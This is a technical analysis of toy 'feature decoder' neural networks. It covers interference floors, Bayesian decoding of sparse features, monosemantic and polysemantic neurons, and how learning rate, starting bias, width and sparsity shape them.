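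Unequal leverage can help when some features are more common than others. Guo and colleagues calculated how the best arrangement changes when activation probabilities differ slightly. More frequent features get more leverage and therefore less interference, and the overall loss falls.

### Random codes already reach the floor

Random codes also have close to the minimum interference, so a trained network that comes close to it has not necessarily found an efficient arrangement. Borobia and colleagues tested codes whose entries were independent draws from a normal distribution. Across seven shapes, with between 4.5 and 85.3 features per dimension, the best linear reading of a random code had between 1.0000 and 1.0005 times the minimum interference. Random directions in many dimensions all have nearly the same leverage, and equal leverage is enough to reach the minimum. Leverage varies more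 in small codes, so small random codes were further above the minimum, by about 1.9% with 100 features in 50 dimensions and about 0.5% with 400 features in 200 dimensions.

A trained code's closeness to the floor is therefore evidence of learning only if the code is closer than a random code of the same shape, and a random code is already almost at the floor. The feature directions that Borobia and colleagues took from language models were all further from the floor than their random counterparts. The feature decoder's projection P is random and fixed, so we can assume that the best linear readings of its input are at the floor. Reading each feature along its own direction is slightly worse, with a mean-square interference weight of about 1/64, or 0.0156.

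Borobia and colleagues also construct a code that is exactly on the interference floor but nearly useless. It has the same dimensions as the feature decoder and consists of eight copies of the same 64 perpendicular directions. Every leverage is 1/8. The reading of a feature picks up seven others at full weight and none of the remaining 504, so q_i is 7, the same as for a random code. But eight features share each direction, so no decoder of any kind can tell which of them is active. In a random code, the same total of 7 comes from 511 features with typical weights of about 0.117. A linear reader explains 12.5% of the variance in both cases, so the difference between the codes shows up only in what a nonlinear reader can do.

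### The best estimate from a noisy reading

Scale the reading of one feature to a gain of 1 and write it as

z = f + η

where f is the feature's value and η is the interference. The decoder sees z and must guess f. Statisticians have long studied this problem with random noise in place of interference. *Needles and straw in haystacks* (2004) treats sequences of numbers that may be mostly zero, observed in Gaussian noise, and represents the prior knowledge about each number as a lump of probability at zero plus a spread-out density. In the feature decoder we know both pieces, because the experimenter chose them: f is zero with probability 1 − ε and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1.

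Let n(z) be the probability density of the reading if the feature is absent, so that z is pure interference, and let g(z) be its density if the feature is present. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the feature is present, given the reading, is

a(z) = ε g(z) / (ε g(z) + (1 − ε) n(z))

After the reading, the possible values of f again form a mixture. *Spike and slab empirical Bayes sparse credible sets* (2018) writes it as a weight of 1 − a(z) on exactly zero and a weight of a(z) on the distribution of f if present. For any guess c, the expected squared error is the variance of this mixture plus the squared distance between c and its mean. The best guess is therefore the mean:

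best estimate = a(z) × E[f | z, present]

The best estimate of a feature is the probability that it is present, given the reading, multiplied by its expected value if it is present. For small readings, the first factor is close to zero. With ε = 1/64, the odds are 63 to 1 against the feature before the reading, and a small reading changes them little because interference often produces small readings. The decoder should therefore nearly ignore small readings. For large readings, the first factor is close to 1 because interference alone rarely produces them, so the estimate depends mainly on the second factor. Near the top of the range, this factor is slightly below the reading, because a reading of 1.0 can come from a value of 0.9 with positive interference but not from 1.1 with negative interference, since the feature never has a value of 1.1.

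*Nonparametric Empirical Bayes Estimation and Testing for Sparse and Heteroscedastic Signals* (2021) describes the same pattern for more general priors. Its estimator pulls readings that look like noise towards zero and pulls signals towards the values common among signals.

Small readings are nearly ignored rather than set to zero because the estimate minimises squared error. If it minimised absolute error, the best guess would be the median of the mixture, which is exactly zero whenever the feature is more likely absent than present.

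### A worked example with 512 features

The figures in this example are a new calculation and do not come from any of the papers. They use the feature decoder's dimensions, N = 512 and d = 64, and assume that the linear readings are at the floor. The variance of the interference is then the expected number of other active features times their mean squared value times the floor. For ε = 1/64 this is

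7.98 × 1/3 × 0.0137 = 0.0365

and the standard deviation σ is 0.19. For ε = 1/256 only about two other features are active, the variance is 0.0091, and σ is 0.095. Guo and colleagues use the same product for the variance in their theory, and like them we treat the interference as Gaussian for now.

The density of the reading if the feature is absent is then a normal curve around zero. If the feature is present, the density is Φ(z/σ) − Φ((z − 1)/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is close to 1 over most of the range. Presence and absence are equally likely where ε g(z) = (1 − ε) n(z), and setting g(z) to 1 gives a good approximation to that point:

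z ≈ σ √(2 ln((1 − ε) / (ε σ √(2π))))

The break-even reading is about 0.60 for ε = 1/64 and about 0.36 for ε = 1/256. Solving the equation without the approximation gives the same values to two decimal places. A rarer feature needs stronger evidence, so lowering ε from 1/64 to 1/256 raises the break-even reading from 3.1 to 3.7 standard deviations. But it also halves the standard deviation, so the reading itself falls.

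| Reading z | Probability present, ε = 1/64 | Best estimate, ε = 1/64 | Probability present, ε = 1/256 | Best estimate, ε = 1/256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.01 | 0.002 |
| 0.4 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.86 | 0.34 |
| 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 0.98 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.92 |

In a one-feature sweep there is no interference, so the reading equals the feature's value and each column of best estimates gives the output curve of an ideal decoder of this kind. At ε = 1/64 the curve is almost flat up to 0.4, rises with an average slope of about 1.8 between 0.4 and 0.8, and then flattens again. A sum of ReLU neurons can only approximate such a curve with straight segments, which is one reason to expect the kinks that Jermyn and colleagues found in their trained networks.

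The best estimate nearly ignores small readings, so it largely misses weak features. At ε = 1/64, about 60% of active features produce readings below the break-even point. On a typical input, about 3.2 of the eight active features produce readings above 0.60, as do an average of 0.44 of the 504 absent ones. Lowering the threshold would catch more of the active features, but it would also let in more of the absent ones, which outnumber them 63 to 1.

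Under the Gaussian assumption, the best estimate explains about 69% of a feature's variance at ε = 1/64 and about 93% at ε = 1/256, while the best linear reading explains 12.5% at both values of ε. For the code made of eight copies, the best estimate is an eighth of the reading, because nothing distinguishes the eight features in a group, and it explains 12.5% however sparse the features are. Two codes with the same leverage and mean-square interference can therefore differ by a factor of more than five in the share of variance a nonlinear decoder recovers.

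### Where the Gaussian assumption fails

A sum of many small independent contributions is roughly Gaussian. The approximation is tolerable with eight contributions but not with two. At ε = 1/256, 13.5% of inputs have no other active feature, so the interference is exactly zero. On some other inputs, four or five features are active and the interference is much larger than usual. The true distribution therefore has a sharper peak and longer tails than a Gaussian with the same variance, so a moderately large reading is more likely to be interference than the calculation suggests.

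If we repeat the calculation with the actual distribution of the number of active features, and with normally distributed interference weights as in a random code, the break-even reading rises from 0.36 to about 0.49 at ε = 1/256, but only from 0.60 to about 0.65 at ε = 1/64. The Gaussian figures for the sparser case (ε = 1/256), including the 93%, are therefore best treated as rough.

In a network that learns its own feature directions, the error may be in the opposite direction. Guo and colleagues trained such networks and compared their loss with a Gaussian prediction. They say the prediction leaves out the fine structure of the learned directions and overestimates the positive interference that passes through the ReLU. Training cannot adjust the directions in P in the feature decoder, so this correction doesn't apply to the decoder's input.

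### Using more than one reading

The best estimate above uses only the feature's own reading. A decoder that uses all 64 numbers can do better in principle. If one reading makes it almost certain that a feature is active at 0.9, the decoder can calculate what that feature adds to every other reading and subtract it. Methods from compressed sensing, the recovery of sparse signals from few measurements, solve for all the active features together.

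Shi and colleagues compare the number of dimensions that different decoders need. For a single linear map to recover every combination of k active features to a fixed accuracy, the width has to grow nearly as k². Sparse optimisation can recover them exactly with a width proportional to k ln(N/k) if the directions are suitable, as random directions usually are. For the feature decoder, k ln(N/k) is about 33 when k = 8 and about 11 when k = 2. The constant of proportionality is not 1 in general, so these values don't prove that 64 dimensions are enough for eight active features. Still, the result means that 69% is not an upper limit for decoders in general. A single layer of ReLU neurons reads all 64 numbers but has only one nonlinear step, so it cannot identify one feature, subtract it and then decode what remains.

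The same expression appears when training determines which features a network represents. Guo and colleagues trained networks on 10,000 statistically identical features, of which 50 were active on average, and varied the width m of the compressed layer. In narrow networks the features split into two groups, one with directions of normal length and one with lengths near zero, which the networks had in effect dropped. Dropping a feature adds roughly its variance to the loss but stops it from interfering with the others. Wider networks represented more features, and above a critical width they represented all of them. This width grows in proportion to k ln(N/k), where k is now the average number of active features. Below it, the loss comes mostly from dropped features and changes little with width. Well above it, the loss comes from interference and falls roughly as 1/m.

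The feature decoder can't make this trade. Even if its output layer ignores a feature, that feature still interferes with the readings of all the others, because P has already mixed it into the 64 input numbers.

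## Experiment: the two parts measured in trained feature decoders

Jermyn and colleagues applied the split to feature decoders with N = 512 features, d = 64 input dimensions and k = 1,024 neurons. They chose networks that were highly monosemantic, a result of starting training from negative biases. They divided the neurons by the sign of their bias and swept one feature at a time from 0 to 1. They plotted four features of a network trained at ε = 1/64 and two of another trained at ε = 1/256, so their findings about kinks come from six curves.

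### The monosemantic part

One of the four features at ε = 1/64 has a single monosemantic neuron. The neuron contributes nothing until the feature's value reaches about 0.4. Above that, its contribution rises steeply and linearly, approaching the true value but staying below it.

The other three features have two monosemantic neurons each. Their curves also rise from zero at about 0.4, but they have a second kink at about 0.8, after which the output stays close to the true value. The slope falls at the second kink, so the neuron that switches on there must have a negative output weight. This second neuron corrects the first one's output at high values rather than duplicating it.

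The best-estimate curve from the theory shows why a second neuron helps. At ε = 1/64, the best estimate is 0.03 for a reading of 0.4, 0.30 for 0.6, 0.73 for 0.8 and 0.85 for 1.0. A straight line from the first of these points to the last matches the estimate at 0.6 but gives only 0.58 at 0.8. A steeper line from the same starting point that reaches 0.73 at 0.8 gives 1.08 at 1.0, which is 0.23 too high. Using one neuron means making one of these errors or a compromise between them, whereas two neurons can follow the steep middle of the curve and then flatten.

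At ε = 1/256, both kinks come earlier. The table compares them with the break-even reading, at which the feature is as likely to be present as absent. The theory gives two values for this reading, one for Gaussian interference and one for the actual distribution of the number of active features.

| ε | First kink | Second kink | Break-even, Gaussian | Break-even, actual distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
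| 1/64 | about 0.4 | about 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| 1/256 | about 0.3 | about 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.49 |

The first kink marks where the output starts to rise, when the feature is still probably absent, and the second marks where the rise is nearly complete. The break-even reading should therefore lie between the two kinks, and it does in both networks. The midpoint of the kinks falls by a quarter, from 0.6 to 0.45. The Gaussian prediction falls too much, by 40%, while the prediction from the actual distribution also falls by a quarter. Jermyn and colleagues give the kinks to only one decimal place, so the close match may be partly luck.

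The two networks differ both in ε and in how quickly training withdrew the negative starting bias, which took ten times longer in the sparser one. Both then trained for a long time without that pull on the biases, so the difference in timing probably has little effect on where the kinks ended up, but a pair of networks that differ only in ε would be better evidence.

The theory suggests that the output falls short at high values more because feature values are capped at 1 than because the feature may be absent. Jermyn and colleagues attribute the shortfall to possible absence. At a reading of 1.0 and ε = 1/64, however, the best estimate is 0.85 even though the probability that the feature is absent is negligible. At a reading of 0.8, the cap accounts for about 0.05 of the shortfall and possible absence for less than 0.02. The sparser network follows the true values more closely at high values,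 which fits both explanations because less interference reduces both effects.

### The polysemantic part

The polysemantic part looks like a straight line in every plot, even though dozens of neurons contribute to it and each could have added a kink. On most features of the ε = 1/64 network, it starts within 0.005 of zero and rises with a slope between 0.09 and 0.16. The slope typically changes by less than 0.01 over the whole sweep.

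Let T be the matrix that Jermyn and colleagues computed for the positive-bias neurons, from all 512 features to all 512 outputs. Its singular values, the factors by which it stretches its principal directions, are all either zero or between 0.99 and 1.03.

These numbers fit an orthogonal projection of rank 64. The ideal output for the task is the feature vector itself, so the ideal matrix would be the identity, which has rank 512. But everything in T passes through the 64 input numbers, so its rank is at most 64. Shi and colleagues give the closest matrix to the identity under this limit, an orthogonal projection that leaves 64 directions of feature space unchanged and sends the other 448 to zero. Its singular values are therefore 64 ones and 448 zeros.

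The projection also determines the average slope. Its trace is the sum of its eigenvalues, which is 64. The trace is also the sum of the 512 diagonal entries, and the diagonal entry for feature i is the slope of output i in the sweep. The average slope is therefore 64/512 = 0.125, which is in the middle of the measured range.

The singular values and the slopes are both needed to show that T is an orthogonal projection. A matrix with 64 singular values of 1 could instead rotate the 64 directions among themselves and have slopes that average zero. With 64 singular values of 1, the trace reaches 64 only if the matrix is an orthogonal projection.

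A projection also predicts how much the slopes should vary. Its diagonal entries are the features' leverages, meaning each feature's share of the 64 dimensions. If the entries of P are independent normal draws, the leverages of 512 features have a standard deviation of about 0.021 around 0.125, and about 91% of them fall between 0.09 and 0.16. This agrees well with the range Jermyn and colleagues report for "most features". They didn't compare each feature's slope with its leverage, a stricter test that needs only P and T.

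### Why the biases are positive and why there are more than d such neurons

A linear map has to transmit negative numbers as well as positive ones, but a ReLU blocks negative numbers. Two opposed neurons per dimension, or 128 neurons for d = 64, can solve this without biases, since ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z. The trained networks instead give each neuron a positive bias large enough that the ReLU's input rarely falls below zero, so the neuron stays on and acts linearly. This takes about half as many neurons.

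The disadvantage of a neuron that is always on is that its bias adds a constant to every output it reaches. Jermyn and colleagues found that these constants nearly cancel in the trained network, with a total below 0.005 in magnitude for each output.

The number of these neurons is close to the input dimension d, with 33 for d = 32, 65 for d = 64 and 130 for d = 128. At d = 64, every network in a series trained with different learning rates had exactly 65. Jermyn and colleagues explain that the number is near d because a map of rank 64 needs at least 64 neurons, and more neurons cannot raise its rank. They say they do not know why the number is always slightly larger.

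The cancellation of the biases gives a possible reason, which the paper does not mention. With exactly 64 neurons, the map could have rank 64 only if the neurons' 64 lists of output weights were linearly independent. But no combination of independent lists with positive coefficients adds up to zero, so the positive biases could not cancel. With a 65th neuron, the lists must be linearly dependent, and cancellation becomes possible. The minimum is therefore d + 1, which matches 33 and 65. For d = 128 the minimum would be 129, so 130 is consistent with this argument, but the extra neuron is unexplained. Its bias may have happened to end up just above the count's cutoff of 0.05.

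### Does the polysemantic part adjust confidence?

Jermyn and colleagues also propose a purpose for T. Features take values down to zero, so the best output is never exactly zero, even when a feature is very unlikely to be present. The monosemantic neurons are off at low values, and on this account the polysemantic neurons tilt every output slightly upwards to reflect the small remaining chance that the feature is present. The adjustment is much the same for every feature, so the slopes should be similar, and they are.

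The slope is larger than this account predicts. At ε = 1/64, the best estimate for a reading of 0.2 is about 0.003, but the polysemantic part gives 0.025, about eight times as much. The account also doesn't explain negative outputs. On inputs with many active features, a projection's output for feature i is the feature's leverage times its best linear reading. When the feature is absent, that reading is negative about half the time, and so is the polysemantic part. Feature values are never negative, so a negative output can't express any degree of confidence that the feature is present.

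We estimate that the tilt, acting alone, would add about seven times as much squared error as it removed. For active features below the first kink, an output of 0.125t instead of zero reduces the squared error by about 0.04 per input, summed over the eight features that are active on average. But the same matrix leaks a little of every active feature into the other outputs. This leakage has a standard deviation of about 0.024 per output, which adds about 0.29 to the squared error over 512 outputs. Training would eliminate a correction that increased the error this much, so some other part of the network must be removing the leakage.

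Research on reconstructing images from incomplete measurements suggests how this could work. *Deep Decomposition Learning for Inverse Imaging Problems* (2019) splits a signal into two components. The pseudo-inverse, a linear map, computes the first component, which contains everything the measurements determine. The second lies in the null space, the set of changes to the signal that leave every measurement the same, so a decoder has to infer it from what signals are usually like. *Data-Consistent Learning of Inverse Problems* (2026) describes null-space networks, which keep an initial reconstruction and let the trained part change only the null-space component, so the final reconstruction still agrees with the measurements.

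For the feature decoder, the measurements are the 64 numbers in x = Pf. T would then supply the component that x determines, and the monosemantic neurons would supply the guess about the rest. Nobody built this division into the feature decoder, but least squares would produce it. Fix the neurons' activations and choose the output weights that minimise the squared error. In a least-squares fit, the prediction for a weighted sum of targets is the same weighted sum of their predictions. Each input number is a weighted sum of the features, and the always-on neurons already carry that number exactly, so the fit must predict it without error. The outputs therefore satisfy

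P y = x

Projecting the 512 outputs back down to 64 dimensions recovers the input. This condition applies to the polysemantic and monosemantic neurons separately, because the monosemantic activations are not linear functions of x. It makes T a projection of rank 64, so T's diagonal entries must average 64/512 = 0.125. It also requires the output weights of every monosemantic neuron to lie in the null space of P.

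A monosemantic neuron therefore needs more than one output weight. If its weight to its own feature's output is 0.875, the smallest set of other weights that satisfies the condition has one weight to each of the other 511 outputs, with a typical size of about 0.015. These weights subtract what T leaks into those outputs. In a one-feature sweep, the leakage should grow until the monosemantic neuron switches on, then shrink. The published plots show only the swept feature's own output, so they cannot confirm this.

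A good ablation for distinguishing the two accounts sets the polysemantic part of every output to zero wherever it is negative and leaves it unchanged elsewhere. If the polysemantic part serves to express confidence, its negative contributions are errors, and removing them should lower the loss. If those contributions are needed to cancel the monosemantic neurons' own small weights, the loss should rise. Deleting all the positive-bias neurons would not distinguish the accounts, because both predict that the loss would rise. Deleting them one at a time would be worse, because the biases cancel only in the full sum and each deletion would leave a constant behind.

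Another ablation would remove the small weights directly. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) trained toy models that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and measured how much the loss changed when they removed each connection between two features. They counted a connection as real if removing it made the loss clearly worse, and as interference if it didn't. In a more elaborate model, real connections and interference overlapped in size, so they could not be distinguished by size alone. In the feature decoder, one would remove all the weights from monosemantic neurons to other features' outputs together, since each is too small to matter alone. The confidence account gives no reason to expect this to increase the loss.

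The two accounts also lead to different predictions for other values of ε, because the best confidence in a small reading depends on how common features are and d/N does not. If the average slope is still 0.125 in the ε = 1/256 network, the slope would be hard to interpret as a confidence setting. Jermyn and colleagues plotted the polysemantic part for two features of that network but did not give its slope.

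### How often a monosemantic neuron fires without its feature

Because the score r tests one feature at a time, a neuron can score 1 and still fire on the combined input from several other features. Suppose a neuron's kink is at 0.4, and three other features each have an input weight 0.2 times that of the neuron's own feature. None of the three can switch the neuron on alone, but if all three have values of 0.7, they contribute 0.42 in total and it fires.

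A rough calculation shows how common this is at ε = 1/64. No linear reading can go below the interference floor on average, so the interference in a typical reading has a standard deviation of at least 0.19 times the gain. The kink at 0.4 is therefore 2.1 standard deviations above zero. If the interference is Gaussian, it exceeds the kink on about 1.8% of inputs. With the actual distribution of the number of active features, the figure is slightly above 2%.

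That is high relative to how often the feature is present, which is on 1.6% of inputs. When present, the feature pushes the neuron past its kink about 60% of the time. The neuron therefore fires on about 0.9% of inputs because its feature is present and on about 1.8% with the feature absent, so two out of three activations are false. If every feature has one such neuron, a typical input activates about five neurons correctly and nine falsely.

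The false activations are much weaker. When interference alone switches the neuron on, it exceeds the kink by an average of 0.07, compared with 0.33 when the feature is present. Inputs that contain the feature account for between 80% and 90% of the neuron's mean squared activation. Whether the neuron can be called monosemantic on realistic inputs therefore depends on whether we count activations or weight them by strength.

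Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026), in *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, use the measure based on strength on a different task, in which the inputs come from 25 clusters and the target depends on a different direction in each cluster. They call a neuron specialised if its weights line up closely with the directions that matter for one cluster, and compute how much of its mean squared activation comes from that cluster. In their ReLU networks, 65.7% of specialised neurons got more than half of their activity from their own cluster. The other third got at least half from other clusters, even though their weights suggested a single role. The share above half was 45.7% with GELU, a smoother relative of the ReLU, and 95.6% with ReGLU, in which each neuron multiplies a ReLU by a second weighted sum. A test on weights or on selected inputs can therefore give a very different result from a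 test on the full input distribution.

The estimate for the feature decoder assumes that a neuron's interference weights are spread evenly around zero. Training may improve on this by making the largest interference weights negative, which would reduce false firing because negative interference cannot switch a neuron on when its feature is absent. This would be harder here than in a network that learns its own feature directions, because P is fixed and each neuron has only 64 adjustable input weights to control its response to 512 features.

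The ε = 1/256 network gives some evidence that training reshapes these weights. The same assumption gives relative weights with a standard deviation of 0.117, so two or three of the other 511 features would each exceed a kink at 0.3 on their own, and the neuron would fail the test based on r. Either training has reduced the largest positive weights, or some neurons in that network count as monosemantic only by the sign of their bias. For a kink at 0.4, the expected number of such features is only 0.16, so there is little conflict at ε = 1/64.

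Because the features are known, an experimenter could replace all these estimates with a count by drawing realistic inputs with feature i switched off and recording how often its neuron fires. Jermyn and colleagues studied firing patterns on inputs with several active features, but they don't report a false-firing rate.

### What the analysis leaves out

The account above covers only networks near the monosemantic end. Jermyn and colleagues also trained decoders that reached the same loss with far more polysemantic neurons, many of which fired for most features. They reordered and compared the firing patterns, held neurons at fixed values, and activated several features at once, but could not work out the algorithm. They were not hopeful that splitting the neurons by bias would help. The two-part description is one solution to the decoding task, and an equally good network may solve it quite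 differently. The condition P y = x could still be checked in those networks, since it doesn't require sorting the neurons. It should hold wherever each input number can be recovered as a weighted sum of the activations.

Jermyn and colleagues did not analyse their other two tasks in this way either. In one, the network must produce a second random projection of the features, and in the other, the absolute values of features that can be positive or negative. The absolute-value task would help test what the polysemantic part is for. When positive and negative values are equally common, a feature has no correlation with its own absolute value, so a linear copy of the input has no obvious use. The positive-bias neurons should therefore largely disappear if they exist to reproduce what the input determines. If they instead exist to keep small outputs above zero, something with a similar effect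 should remain, though it would have to respond to both signs.

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the split in the feature decoder since 2022. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of interpretability research, cites the study for its finding that wider layers are less polysemantic. Bhagat and colleagues ran similar one-feature sweeps, but in networks trained on a different task. The slopes, singular values and neuron counts therefore come from one group's networks. Repeating the measurements would take little work or compute, because the training code is public and each network has only about 590,000 trained weights and biases.

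## Experiment: training conditions that shift work between the two kinds of neuron

The decoders analysed above were highly monosemantic because Jermyn and colleagues started their biases well below zero. The same architecture trained on the same task can also end up with mostly polysemantic neurons, depending on the learning rate, the starting bias, any penalty on activations, the number of neurons, and how many features are active at once. Jermyn and colleagues varied each of these while keeping N at 512 and, except where noted, d at 64, k at 1,024 and ε at 1/64. They report losses as curves rather than numbers, so we can tell which networks did better but not by exactly how much.

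### Learning rate

The first experiment started the biases near zero and varied only the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had one monosemantic neuron and five had two, for a total of 513 monosemantic neurons out of 1,024. At low rates, many neurons were polysemantic, and most of those fired for most features. The final losses were the same, or slightly lower at the higher rates, so you could not tell from the loss alone that the networks work differently. Networks trained on features with unequal frequencies showed the same pattern.

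Jermyn and colleagues weakly believe that these networks lie in separate basins, regions of weight space that training cannot leave without first increasing the loss. If a path of equal loss connected the networks, they would expect the number of monosemantic neurons to keep drifting after the loss levels off, but it mostly doesn't. Measuring the loss along a path between two trained networks would be a more direct test, which they did not do.

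The networks trained at higher rates also had more negative biases, and a result about a simpler task may explain why. In *Learning threshold neurons via the "edge of stability"*, Ahn, Bubeck and colleagues (2022) trained a network to output the sign of a signal that appears in one coordinate of the input, while every coordinate carries noise. All the network's ReLU neurons share one bias b, which starts at zero. A negative b would block the noise. With 200 coordinates, b stayed close to zero at learning rates below about 0.0006 and became clearly negative above that.

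Their explanation uses a simplified loss, ℓ(A·g(b)), where A is proportional to the sum of the output weights, g(b) is the average activation that noise produces in a neuron with bias b, and ℓ is lowest at zero. As long as A is not zero, lowering b reduces the loss by reducing g(b). With small steps, A settles at zero and the downward pull on b disappears. With large steps, A keeps overshooting zero, so the pull continues until g(b) is small enough for the oscillation to die out. Above the critical learning rate, 8π/d² for d coordinates, A cannot settle while b is still zero.

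Nobody appears to have tested this mechanism in the feature decoder, which differs in having 1,024 separate biases, a squared-error loss and an optimiser that rescales the steps for each layer. Jermyn and colleagues also describe a steady increase in monosemantic neurons with learning rate rather than a sudden jump, although 1,024 neurons with slightly different thresholds could produce a gradual change.

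Large steps can also line neurons up with features when there are no biases. *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features* (2022) trained two-layer ReLU networks without biases to imitate another network. With small steps, the neurons' weights stayed close to their random starting values, while with large steps they clustered along the directions the other network used. *Where Do Large Learning Rates Lead Us?* (2024) lists further studies in which larger learning rates led to sparser activations, including in deep networks. The learning rate's effect in the decoder therefore fits a wider pattern, and the negative biases may be only part of the cause.

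### Starting bias

Since monosemantic neurons have negative biases, Jermyn and colleagues tried starting all the biases near −1. With their random starting weights, the typical input to a neuron is about √ε in size, or 1/8 at ε = 1/64. A bias of −1 is about eight times larger, so at first no neuron fires.

Training then stalls. The gradient for an output weight is proportional to the neuron's activation, which is zero. The gradients for the input weights and the bias are also zero, because a ReLU is flat below its threshold. To restart training, Jermyn and colleagues added a small weight decay on the biases alone, which shrinks each one slightly towards zero at every step. Eventually some inputs activate some neurons, their gradients become nonzero, and the network starts to learn. They switched the decay off for the last half of training, so the final network minimises the ordinary loss.

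This produces monosemantic neurons, probably because each neuron first fires on inputs containing a strong feature that its random weights partly match. It learns only from the inputs on which it fires, so its weights come to match that feature more closely. By contrast, a neuron whose bias starts near zero fires on about half of all inputs and receives gradients from nearly every feature.

Networks that started with negative biases became highly monosemantic at every learning rate tested, including very low ones. Their losses were similar to or slightly lower than those of networks whose biases started near zero. For ReLU neurons, the starting bias doesn't need to be exactly −1. When it was below about −√ε, 30% to 50% of neurons became monosemantic, which is 0.6 to 1 per feature. Above that value, the number fell quickly.

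The starting bias matters more with GELU, a smoother relative of the ReLU. The number of monosemantic neurons peaked sharply at a starting bias of about −1, close to the lowest point of the GELU curve. Scaling a ReLU's input scales its output, but GELU has a fixed scale. Jermyn and colleagues therefore recommend starting with weights small enough that the initial activations are small on that scale, since otherwise the bias would make little difference. They do not know why particular starting biases work best.

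A more common way to make activations sparse is an L1 penalty, which adds a multiple of the summed activations to the loss. Networks with this penalty and a starting bias near zero also became more monosemantic. Networks that started with a negative bias matched the best of these in the number of monosemantic neurons, with a similar or lower task loss. Too strong a penalty makes the network less accurate, and too weak a penalty leaves more polysemantic neurons. With the bias method, fast decay leaves more polysemantic neurons and slow decay makes training take longer.

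The penalty changes which networks minimise the loss, while the starting bias only affects which minimum the training reaches. A network can reduce an L1 penalty without changing its outputs by making its input weights and biases smaller and its output weights larger. Jermyn and colleagues mention no limit on the output weights that would prevent this, so the strength of the penalty may not mean much outside their training set-up.

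### Number of neurons

Jermyn and colleagues next varied the number of neurons, training networks of each width with initial biases either near zero or near −1. The loss fell as they added neurons, but improved very little once there were more neurons than features. The number of monosemantic neurons kept rising with width, but their share of all neurons peaked when the network had as many neurons as features. Jermyn and colleagues suspect that longer training would raise that share in the widest networks.

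| Neurons | Loss with the negative start, compared with the start near zero |
|---|---|
| 16 to 128 | indistinguishable |
| 256, 384 and 512 | slightly worse |
| more than 512 | better |

The negative start makes these networks more monosemantic without raising the loss at widths up to 128 neurons. At 256 and 384 neurons, still fewer than the number of features, the more monosemantic networks had slightly higher loss, so Jermyn and colleagues overstate the result when they conclude that the loss doesn't rise even if features outnumber neurons. The paper doesn't report repeated runs at each width, so we can't tell whether such small differences are reliable. But the differences at 256, 384 and 512 neurons are all in the same direction, and Jermyn and colleagues treat the pattern as real.

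The neurons needed for the linear part of the output may explain the width at which the negative start begins to help. In the monosemantic networks with d = 64, about 65 neurons carry that part, so giving each of the 512 features its own neuron as well takes about 577. A network with 256 neurons would have only about 191 left for the 512 features, so it has to share neurons or leave most features to the linear part. The negative start begins to help somewhere above 512 neurons, which fits this estimate, but only a finer series of widths could confirm it.

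According to *Unboxing the Black Box*, it is unclear whether monosemanticity helps or harms performance in larger networks. The paper cites one study in which reducing monosemanticity improved performance and another in which monosemanticity rose with a model's capacity.

Extra neurons also take a lot of computation, because each one in the decoder adds 577 weights and biases. Jermyn and colleagues tried to reduce this by deleting a random set of connections before training. Deleting even a modest share of them raised the loss so much that a smaller network with all its connections did better for the same amount of computation.

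Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, had more success with sparse connections. Their networks judged logical formulas that are true if all four variables in at least one clause are true. They trained a network with eight neurons on eight clauses, split each neuron into two that each read half of its inputs, and continued training with the same number of nonzero weights. Accuracy was 78.7% without splitting, 88.7% when they divided the inputs at random, and 99.4% when they kept each clause's variables together. They calculated that splitting each neuron in two at random reduces the expected number of collisions between four-variable clauses to about 1/128 of its original value, because two clauses collide only if all eight of their variables end up in the same half.

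Timing may explain part of the difference. Kong and colleagues removed connections from a network that had already learned something, while Jermyn and colleagues fixed the missing connections before training. The inputs also differ. In the logical task, a neuron needs only four variables to recognise a clause. In the decoder, the random projection spreads every feature over all 64 input numbers. By the formula for the interference floor, a neuron that reads only 32 of them faces interference of about 15 times a feature's variance, instead of 7. But the difference in inputs can't be the whole explanation, because splitting also helped Kong and colleagues classify images from the output of a pretrained vision model, which probably spreads information about each class over many numbers too.

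### How many features are active at once

The number of monosemantic neurons peaked at about ε = 1/32, where an input has 16 active features on average. The declines on either side of the peak had different causes.

The fraction of monosemantic neurons falls at lower ε because of the training method. When features are rare, each one appears less often in training, so the network learns more slowly. With a fixed decay rate, most of the negative bias disappears before the network has learned most features. Slower decay produced more monosemantic neurons, and Jermyn and colleagues expect that even slower decay and longer training would keep the fraction high.

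The fall at higher ε reflects a change in what the decoder can recover. Compressed sensing can recover m active features exactly from on the order of m ln(N/m) random measurements, and the decoder always has 64 measurements. The table lists m ln(N/m) for four frequencies, along with the standard deviation of the interference in a linear reading, calculated as in the theory section after subtracting the constant average.

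| ε | Active features on average, m | m ln(N/m) | Standard deviation of interference | Monosemantic neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/64 | 8 | 33 | 0.19 | many, if the bias decays slowly |
| 1/32 | 16 | 55 | 0.27 | peak |
| 1/8 | 64 | 133 | 0.51 | near the change from mostly monosemantic to mostly polysemantic features |
| 1/4 | 128 | 177 | 0.69 | almost none |

Jermyn and colleagues treat the logarithm as roughly 1 and expect recovery to change from exact to approximate at about 64 active features. With the logarithm included, the required number of measurements passes 64 at about 20 active features, close to where monosemantic neurons start to disappear. The constant factor is unknown, so this agreement could be a coincidence.

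The interference column shows more directly why monosemantic neurons stop being useful. At ε = 1/4, the interference has a standard deviation of 0.69 while the features never exceed 1, so a threshold high enough to block most of the interference would also block nearly all the features. Near 64 active features, Jermyn and colleagues saw the heavily polysemantic neurons gradually become more numerous and more active as the monosemantic ones faded, with no sudden switch between solutions.

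This trend is the opposite of the one in the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, where neurons became more polysemantic as features became rarer. The difference comes from where the compression happens. Those models learn which features to pack together, and packing causes less error when features rarely coincide. In the decoder, the random projection has already mixed all the features, so the neurons have to separate them, which is easier when few are active.

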